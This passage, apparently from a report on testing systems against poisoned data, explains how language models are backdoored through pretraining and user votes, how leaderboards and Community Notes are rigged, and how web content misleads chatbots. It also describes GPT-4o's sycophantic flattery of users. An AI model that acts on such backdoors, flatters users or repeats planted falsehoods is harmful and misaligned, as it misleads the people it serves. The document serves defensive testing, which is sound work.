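| 2 billion | 40bn | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140bn | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260bn | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

If the share were what mattered, the largest model should have needed thousands of documents. It needed no more than 250.

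A scenario that sets the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data can mislead. If a developer poisons 0.001% of the training tokens for both the smallest and the largest model, the smallest gets about 70 poisoned documents, too few to plant the backdoor, and the largest gets about 1,550, about six times as many as needed. The developer might conclude that large models are more fragile, when the main difference was the number of poisoned documents. Reporting that number as well as the percentage would prevent this mistake.

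Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. The backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. An open model with a similar German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the clean version on each of eight standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

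The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. Further training can also weaken a backdoor. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly reduced its German backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose the corrective examples so precisely.

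Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Do 250 documents always suffice?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a much more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a user's computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the backdoor worked at least once.

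When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded 13.1% of the time on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so these scores did not reveal the poisoning. With a rare string as the trigger, the success rate on the largest model was only 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison for that trigger to 2,500 documents, the rate in a single run was 1.4%.

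That is ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, and the effect was far weaker, so 250 is not a general threshold. The experiment shows that a backdoor from pretraining can survive a long series of clean training stages. It leaves open whether the number of documents needed for this more complex backdoor stays constant as the training data grows, because models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

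Other poisons fade during clean fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the share of test questions on which the model preferred the favoured company rose by about 19 percentage points, both for a model with 65 million parameters and for one with 1.3 billion. After clean fine-tuning, the small model kept 7.4 points of the shift and the large one kept only 2.6, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was strongest in their largest model. One possible reason for the difference is that a backdoor stays inactive during clean training, so there is little for the training to correct, while a general preference can affect many ordinary answers.

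An earlier study, summarised in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), also found that whether poisoning has lasting effects depends on the attacker's goal. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had lasting effects for three of four goals, but a backdoor meant to bypass the model's safety rules mostly did not last. Developers therefore have to test the finished model as well as the pretrained one.

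Clean data can make a poison stronger. For *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data, but this copy still answered in English. When the team mixed in 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

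Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the 5,000 poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so training can link German to either one, and it mostly picks the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when a user mentions the trigger is

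L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), which is about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), about 0.76.

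The formula doesn't cover every case, since one model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The experiments also used small models and relied mostly on fine-tuning. Still, a developer who tests a supplier's data separately could find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data. A shock test should therefore add its planted poison to the full training mixture.

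### False facts without a trigger

An attacker who wants every user to get a false answer doesn't need a trigger. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, and his team studied this threat in medicine and published their results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding medical misinformation that an AI system had written. Corrupting just 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medically harmful answers. At that level, more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. (Clean models make medical mistakes too, so the poison need not account for all of these.)

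The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team tried. This is probably because the benchmarks sample questions from across medicine, while the poison concerned selected topics. A hospital that chose its model by benchmark scores would have had no reason to reject a poisoned one.

The team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. This assumes that the poisoned share of tokens has to stay at 0.001%, which is 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. The number of articles needed could be lower if false facts behave like the gibberish backdoor. But unlike a made-up trigger word, a false claim has to compete with true articles on the same subject. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned tokens matters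 to some extent. With the share fixed at 0.001%, the shift in preference before fine-tuning was 3.0 points for the smallest model and 11.2 for the largest, which was trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens. But the models also differed in size, so the number of tokens may not fully explain the difference.

Oermann's team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A hospital would also need to know how often the checker flags correct advice.

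Direct questions about a planted fact are a better test than a general benchmark, but they don't reliably predict how the model will use the fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of a set of capitals. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the city that best fit the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with a model trained on true statements.

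Direct questions can also mislead a tester the other way, by missing an effect on decisions. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions. Some of those 15 answers left out the inflated number, so a test that searched only for "183" would have missed them.

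### A guarantee by vote

All these tests use poison that somebody chose. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead proves a bound on what any poison of a given size can do. The method works for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers.

Suppose the bank uses 100 models. It sorts its training records into 100 parts with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each record's contents into a number from 1 to 100. The number depends only on the record, so adding one record doesn't move any others. The bank trains a separate model on each part, using a procedure that always produces the same model from the same data. For each new application, the 100 models vote, and the bank uses the answer with the most votes.

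Now suppose an application gets 80 votes to reject and 20 to approve. A poisoned record that a broker adds lands in one part, so it can affect only one model and change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from "reject" to "approve" and narrows the gap of 60 by two. After 29 such records, the vote is 51 to 49 and the bank still rejects the application. The thirtieth makes it 50 to 50. The broker therefore needs at least 30 records, or 31 if the bank's rule is to reject in a tie. In general, the answer is safe against r added records, where

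r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

Here n₁ is the winner's vote count, n₂ is the runner-up's, and t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if not. The brackets mean rounding down. An employee who alters existing records may need only half as many changes, because altering a record can move it to a different part and so affect two models.

This guarantee holds for any poison, even a kind nobody has thought of. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger works only because of poisoned training data. It also applies to poison already in the records. If no more than 29 records are poison, removing those would still leave the application rejected. But the guarantee doesn't show that the rejection is correct, and it is weak when the vote is close. A result of 55 to 45 is safe against only four or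 five added records.

The guarantee makes the bank's system less accurate, because each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the results for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images. This required a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and so more than 1,000 models. Each model saw fewer than 60 of the 60,000 training images, which was enough because digits are simple. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the guarantee covered only nine added images.

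Training the 100 models need not take much more computation than training one on all the data, but the bank has to store every model and run all of them for each application. The method would be impractical for large language models. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models. Each would get 520 million of Souly and colleagues' 260 billion tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Voting is also harder when models write free text.

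*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees than the earlier method from the same data by using each record in several models. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the individual models learn as much as possible from their data.

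### Filters, provenance and unknown poison

Developers of large language models try to keep poison out of the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how well standard filters block text planted in the comments under web pages. They added simulated comments to saved copies of pages instead of posting on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text. Filters for quality and language then let through 5.5% of those. At these rates, planted text would get through on about 0.13% of all pages, which is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large training collection.

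The filters removed most of the planted text, but they measure the quality of a page's writing, not its intent. Pages with ordinary comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. The estimate also relies on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims. A developer who tested only with gibberish would wrongly conclude that rewriting solves the problem.

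Provenance checks look at where a document came from, so they don't depend on recognising the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing saved copies of a page to see what has been added. These checks would miss poison written by a trusted contributor. For agents, Hu and colleagues also recommend checking risky commands before the agent runs them, which doesn't depend on finding the poison.

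A developer who has planted a backdoor knows which trigger to try, but doesn't know which one an attacker would have used. Three words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁵ triggers, and the model may behave normally after all but one of them. Finding that a model resists 250 planted documents is therefore little evidence that its real training data is clean.

Planting poison in training data is useful for testing the people and software that look for it. Before the raw data is filtered, one team can add several kinds of poison, such as gibberish, false claims and a backdoor with an ordinary-looking trigger. The team keeps the details from the colleagues who must find them. If the searchers miss half of what was planted, their failure to find an attacker's poison is only weak evidence that there is none. Even if they find all of it, an attacker may have used a kind that the team didn't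 think of.

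## How are systems that learn from users tested against bots and trolls?

A shop that ranks products by customer ratings takes its data from strangers, so an attacker needs only some accounts to distort the rankings. Video sites that count clicks, social networks that act on users' reports and chatbots that retrain on users' votes have the same weakness. Users exploited it by hand when they taught the chatbot Tay to post abuse. Testers usually ask how many fake accounts it takes to change a result and what those accounts cost. They mostly work on a copy of the system or on old data, because rigging votes on a live site would mislead its real users.

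### Ten fake ratings

Suppose 40 customers have given a kettle an average of 3.2 stars, or 128 stars in total. The seller adds ten fake five-star ratings, and the average rises to (128 + 50)/50 = 3.56.

The shop could instead use the median, which is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted. Or it could count each rating from an account less than a month old as a fifth of a rating. The table compares these rules, assuming that the customers gave six one-star ratings, six two-star, ten three-star, ten four-star and eight five-star, and that only the fake accounts are new.

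| Fake five-star ratings | 0 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.20 | 3.33 | 3.56 | 3.89 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average, new accounts discounted | 3.20 | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.40 |

Three fake ratings don't move the median, but ten raise it by a whole star. A median protects against extreme values, but a five-star scale has none, so the attacker only needs enough fake ratings. Discounting ratings from new accounts works better, until the seller buys accounts a few months in advance and the third row becomes the same as the first. The discount also reduces the influence of genuine new customers. A tester should try both new and aged accounts, and check how much the rule changes the scores of products that nobody attacked.

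### Fake profiles in recommender systems

A recommender predicts what each user will like from the choices of users with similar tastes. In a shilling attack, someone uses fake accounts to manipulate these predictions. An account that has rated only the target item resembles no other user and has little influence, so the attacker gives each fake account a history of other ratings. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes "push" attacks, which give the target the highest rating, from "nuke" attacks, which give it the lowest.

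*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) names four classic ways to fill in the rest of the profile. A random attack rates other products at random, and an average attack gives each of them a score close to its usual one. A bandwagon attack adds bestsellers, because many real customers have rated those too. A segment attack picks products that a chosen group likes, such as teapots if the seller wants to reach tea drinkers.

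Testers measure how much more often the target item is recommended, how much recommendations worsen for ordinary users and what each fake account costs. Suppose the shop shows 10,000 customers ten recommendations each. After the seller adds 50 fake profiles at $3 apiece, the kettle appears in 700 customers' lists instead of 100. The seller has paid $150 for 600 extra appearances, or 25 cents each. To measure the effect on customers, the tester hides one past purchase per customer and counts how often the ten recommendations include it. If that share falls only from 30.0% to 29.8%, the shop will not detect the attack from its usual accuracy figures.

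Older attacks left statistical traces, such as dozens of accounts with nearly identical ratings. Language models make these traces easier to avoid. The agents in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* pose as customers, rate products and write reviews, which earlier attacks mostly neglected. They raised the target's ranking substantially. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) generates profiles that imitate the additional information some recommenders use alongside ratings.

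Defenders also use language models. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first screens accounts for odd behaviour, which takes little computation, and then has a language model read the titles and descriptions of the products that each suspect account chose. The method worked against six known kinds of attack and some previously unseen ones. But an attacker who knows about the language model check can use another language model to pick products that belong together, so testers should include this adaptive attack.

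### Bots on a copy of the site

Adding fake rows to a table of ratings shows how the recommender would respond to them, but not whether the fake accounts behind them would have passed the sign-up checks or how other users would have reacted. Testing those requires a simulation in which bots use the site.

Facebook described an early example, called WW, in *WES* (2020). WW was a scaled-down Facebook that ran on the real platform's several hundred million lines of code but kept its bots away from real users. Some bots acted as ordinary people, while others tried to break Facebook's rules so that engineers could find and fix weaknesses in the software meant to stop them. Most simulations use a simplified model of the platform, which may leave out a bug that an attacker would use. WW avoided that problem by running the real code, but its results still depended on whether the bots behaved like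 people.

Language models have made more lifelike bots possible. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University filled a simulated town with 25 language-model agents, which made plans, passed on news and organised a party. Park's team later interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave each person's transcript to a separate agent. The agents predicted people's answers to a long-running American social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their answers, an agent 85% as accurate would get about 68% right.

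That is a good match for opinions, but a survey doesn't show how people click when a post makes them angry, or what a paid troll does after a ban. Agents that share a model may also act too much alike, as they did in the simulated stock market, where 400 of them sold at almost the same moment. A simulation is therefore better for finding weaknesses and comparing defences than for predicting how many fake accounts a real attack would need.

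### Agreement between people who usually disagree

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the corrections. X publishes about one in ten of these Community Notes. It looks for notes rated well by people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. If it only counted votes, the largest group of raters could publish whatever it liked. Meta has adopted the same open-source algorithm.

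The core of the algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous the user is. The software infers the user's viewpoint, f_u, from past ratings as a position on a single line, which usually corresponds to political leaning. The note has its own position on that line, f_n. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. A note normally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5.

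In an example with μ = 0.17, all raters have average generosity (i_u = 0), and some are at −0.5 on the line and others at +0.5. If all of them find a note helpful, the equation gives f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.83, well above the threshold. If instead 80 raters at +0.5 find the note helpful and 20 at −0.5 do not, the best fit is f_n = 1 and i_n = 0.33, so the note misses the threshold despite 80% approval, and would still miss it with another thousand supporters at +0.5.

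This leaves out the penalties that X's software puts on large values. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) calculates that they have the same effect on i_n as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. The unanimous note therefore needs nine ratings before its score passes 0.40.

### How many raters can fake a consensus?

An attacker who wants to publish a bad note needs fake accounts that look like two opposing groups. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, tested this on a copy of X's data with 127 million ratings. Each fake account first rates existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. X publishes its ratings with a 48-hour delay, so the attacker can train a small model to predict a note's position from its text. In the simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each and were then spread between −0.4 and 0.4, the range that contains a large share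 of real users. In the second stage, accounts from both sides praise the bad note.

The team then counted how many extra ratings would lift each recent note over the threshold. Fewer than ten would lift 7.0% of notes with below-median scores, or 10.7% if the attacker could also use more extreme viewpoints. Fewer than ten could not lift any note that raters had clearly rejected, with a score under −0.05. The calculation also showed that a "not helpful" vote can raise a note's score. This can happen when the note's supporters all sit on one side and the vote comes from someone further out on that side, because the software then attributes more of the disagreement to viewpoint.

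The attack costs $30.50 per note if it only has to beat the core formula. That covers phone numbers for ten accounts at $3 a month each and ten votes at five cents of labour each. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and real users who see a bad note may vote it down again.

X has since added a defence that Selvam and colleagues helped design. X asks some users to rate notes they did not choose, recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can no longer send every account to the target note. If X asked only one account in a hundred, the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, and the cost would rise to roughly $3,000.

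Suppressing a good note is easier than publishing a bad one. Laprevotte simulated suppressing 10,000 good notes and publishing 10,000 bad ones, using accounts with an established rating history.

| Coordinated accounts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published notes suppressed | 24.4% | 66.4% | 82.9% | 92.6% |
| Pending notes published | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.3% | 66.5% |

One hostile account can remove almost a quarter of the published notes because many of them barely qualified. Their median score in Laprevotte's version of the algorithm was 0.416. That version is approximate, since it passes about 60% of the notes that X's core formula published, and the simulation leaves out other users' reactions. The exact percentages may be well off, but the two rows differ so much when there are few accounts that the difference probably holds on X too.

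Laprevotte proposes publishing more notes by precedent. A note qualifies if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X has already published, and if it would still qualify after one more hostile rating. This rule reduces the share of notes that one account can suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but it increases the share of pending notes that five accounts can publish from 4.0% to 17.7%. The rule would have looked like a clear improvement if only suppression had been tested. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more weight to raters with better records.

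In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a larger campaign that tries to suppress every helpful note from one side. They ran X's code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters, so they knew which notes really were helpful. When about 20% of raters joined the campaign, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes and treated the other side's notes as before. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

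X's filter is meant to stop bad raters by ignoring anyone for whom fewer than two thirds of their ratings agree with the algorithm's verdicts. It worked well while bad raters were scarce. In a version of the test where they voted down helpful notes from both sides, the filter failed once they made up about 12% of raters. By then their votes had changed the verdicts, so the bad raters appeared to be the reliable ones.

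Five percent of X's 1.15 million raters would be about 58,000 people, compared with Laprevotte's single account. That large number is reassuring only about campaigns against thousands of notes, because a company that wants to remove one embarrassing note needs just a handful of accounts. A scenario therefore has to specify the attacker's goal as well as the number of accounts.

The simulated raters gave "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings in almost the same proportions as real raters. But Truong and colleagues found that several different settings could produce those proportions, so the match doesn't prove that individual simulated raters behave realistically. The algorithm also left 30 to 40% of helpful notes unpublished when there were no bad raters, and a tester has to subtract that baseline to measure the effect of an attack.

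### Rigging a league table of models

Many developers and customers judge chatbots by the rankings on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score s for each model, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

If model A's score is 0.04 higher than model B's, A should win 51% of their contests. Models near each other in the ranking can be that close, so a small change in their scores may reverse their order.

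To rig the vote, an attacker must first work out which model wrote which answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this easy. Asking "Who are you?" usually works, but the site discards votes when an answer names its model. The team instead collected each model's answers to the same question and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. With well-chosen questions, the classifier identified most models more than 95% of the time.

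They then simulated the attack on 1.7 million past votes. The attacker votes only when one of the two models seems to be the target, so most of the attacker's effort goes into waiting for the target to appear.

| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Contests viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Without defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. The site's best chance to stop it comes from the number of contests the attacker must view. If each account could view 100 contests a day, reaching first place would take 2,060 days of use, spread over as many accounts as the attacker could get.

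*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a target model's ranking with much less waiting for that model to appear in a vote. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can still help the target. For example, if model B is just above the target, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score. In one simulation, this method moved a model up 15 places. Without rigging, the model gained only one place while about 27,000 new votes came in.

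Both teams warned the site in the summer and autumn of 2024. Its operators said they knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. They already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for suspicious users. They also worked with Huang and colleagues on adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from bots. Huang and colleagues tried to catch attackers by comparing their votes with those of ordinary users. In contests without the target, this caught an attacker who voted at random but not one who copied the public ranking. The site could catch the second attacker by publishing slightly altered scores and watching for users who followed them, but this would make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

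Newer attacks don't need fake opinions. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 votes on 55 models. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when they added contests in Hungarian, a language in which it did comparatively well. Each vote could be honest, so a search for dishonest voters would find nothing. A developer can also enter copies of another model that usually loses to the developer's own model but beats its rivals. Adding copies alone raised models by up to 15 places, and combining copies with chosen questions raised them by up to 45.

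The site can counter the first trick by giving each language or topic a fixed weight. Fleisig and colleagues tried to counter the second by giving less weight to wins by weak models. With this change, the largest gain from copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

The number of rigged votes needed to move a model up a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the ranking's total votes. In the test set of 100,000 votes, moving up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. Arena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, so the same move there might take up to 100,000. Its smaller rankings, such as the one for code, are about the size of the test set, so they are much easier to rig.

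A change of rank is also an overly sensitive measure of damage. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in 100,000, can change which models rank highest, even if nobody cheats. If an attack moves a model from second to first, the two may have been practically tied beforehand, so testers should also report the change in score.

### Votes that retrain a chatbot

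Rigged votes on a ranking mislead the people who read it, but when a developer trains a model on users' votes, rigged votes change what the model tells everyone. Training makes an answer more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down. Users can't write the answers themselves, so an attacker seems able to do little.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way round that limit. Their attacker asks the model to flip a coin and say that a "wag" is an African jungle animal if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. The coin flip matters because the attacker can't upvote an answer the model never gives, and the model would learn little from upvotes on an answer it always gives.

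The team simulated one such user among ordinary ones by including 200 malicious votes in a set of 2,000, then trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on the set. Before training, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added "What is a wag?" to the end of each request. Its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

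As with poisoned documents in pretraining, the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. For invented financial news, the model picked the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones.

Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is. When Hillel and colleagues simply asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer in all their standard tests. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were malicious, it repeated the false claim only 16% of the time. The attack worked better at making the model write insecure code. After 200 malicious votes, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of the programs it wrote. The team suggests that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

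Nobody ran this attack on a commercial chatbot. A company could limit how many of one person's votes enter training, or discard requests that dictate both possible answers. A tester should run the attack against those defenses, then spread the same votes over several accounts and reword the requests to see whether the defenses still work.

### A bad signal without an attacker

Honest votes can also teach a model the wrong thing. Meta has trained models on the "Love" reactions that users give to about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) notes that this signal sometimes penalizes proper refusals, since few users react to a refusal with "Love".

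OpenAI had a larger failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

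OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a likely cause of the sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The votes probably increased the flattery because people tend to prefer agreeable answers. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the votes from that of the other changes.

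OpenAI tested the update and its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that decided a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, and went ahead because they seemed to like it. But in this trial OpenAI measured, among other things, the share of thumbs-up votes, which had helped cause the problem and which a model can raise by flattering people. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before each release and treat it as a reason to stop the release.

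A developer can run a shock test for this fault without bots by training several copies of the model, giving users' votes a different weight in each, and asking every copy the same questions from people who are plainly wrong. A dose-response curve then shows how often the model agrees with them as the weight rises. Someone other than the users has to decide which answers are right. The developer should also test all planned changes together, because OpenAI's changes looked harmless individually.

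## How are chatbots and agents tested against planted web content?

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a web page can be enough to mislead them, without fake accounts or rigged votes. Testers measure this weakness by asking chatbots about known false stories, or by planting false text in a private collection of documents that the chatbot searches.

### Training or live search?

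Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. A developer may collect the page as training data, and the model may repeat its claim months later without searching the web. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor this way. The chatbot may also find the page in a live search and base its answer on it. This can work within days of publication, but it stops working once the page disappears or better pages outrank it.

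To tell the routes apart, a tester asks each question twice, once with search switched on and once with it off.

| | Search on: false answer | Search on: correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Search off: false answer** | The model may have learned the claim | The model may have learned the claim, but search corrects it |
| **Search off: correct or no answer** | The claim came from search | The planted text had no visible effect |

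A false answer with search off doesn't prove that the model learned the claim in training, because some models accept whatever a question assumes. If a user asks why a minister resigned, the model may invent a reason even though the minister is still in office. The tester also needs to ask about false stories that nobody has published. If a model with search off accepts 12% of the planted stories and 10% of the unpublished ones, training explains only about two percentage points. The model also can't have learned a story in training if the story first appeared after the developer finished collecting training data.

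The Institute of the Estonian Language ran its benchmark with search off, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). It used neutral questions, questions that treated a piece of propaganda as true, and questions designed to draw out a falsehood, in English, Estonian and Russian. Anthropic's Claude models took six of the top ten places. The results are evidence about what the models had learned, but a model that did well could still repeat false claims from a page it found in a search.

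### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over planted text concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, investigated it in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network's roughly 150 sites republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

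NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims.

NewsGuard warned about both routes, but its clearest examples point to search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025 claiming that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March, so the developer had almost no time to train a model on the article.

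Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the claim.

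All 34 links came from questions about narrow stories, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from the three questions about broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to "data voids", topics with so little reliable information that a chatbot's search may find only the bad sources.

The two explanations are compatible. Reliable outlets rarely write about an event that never happened, so anyone who invents a story also creates the void around it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. Their results are good evidence that the network had not shifted these chatbots' answers on the war in general, but weaker evidence about newly invented stories. Each question produced 32 of the 416 answers, so one awkward question could account for most of the 21 false ones.

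### Why the rates differ so much

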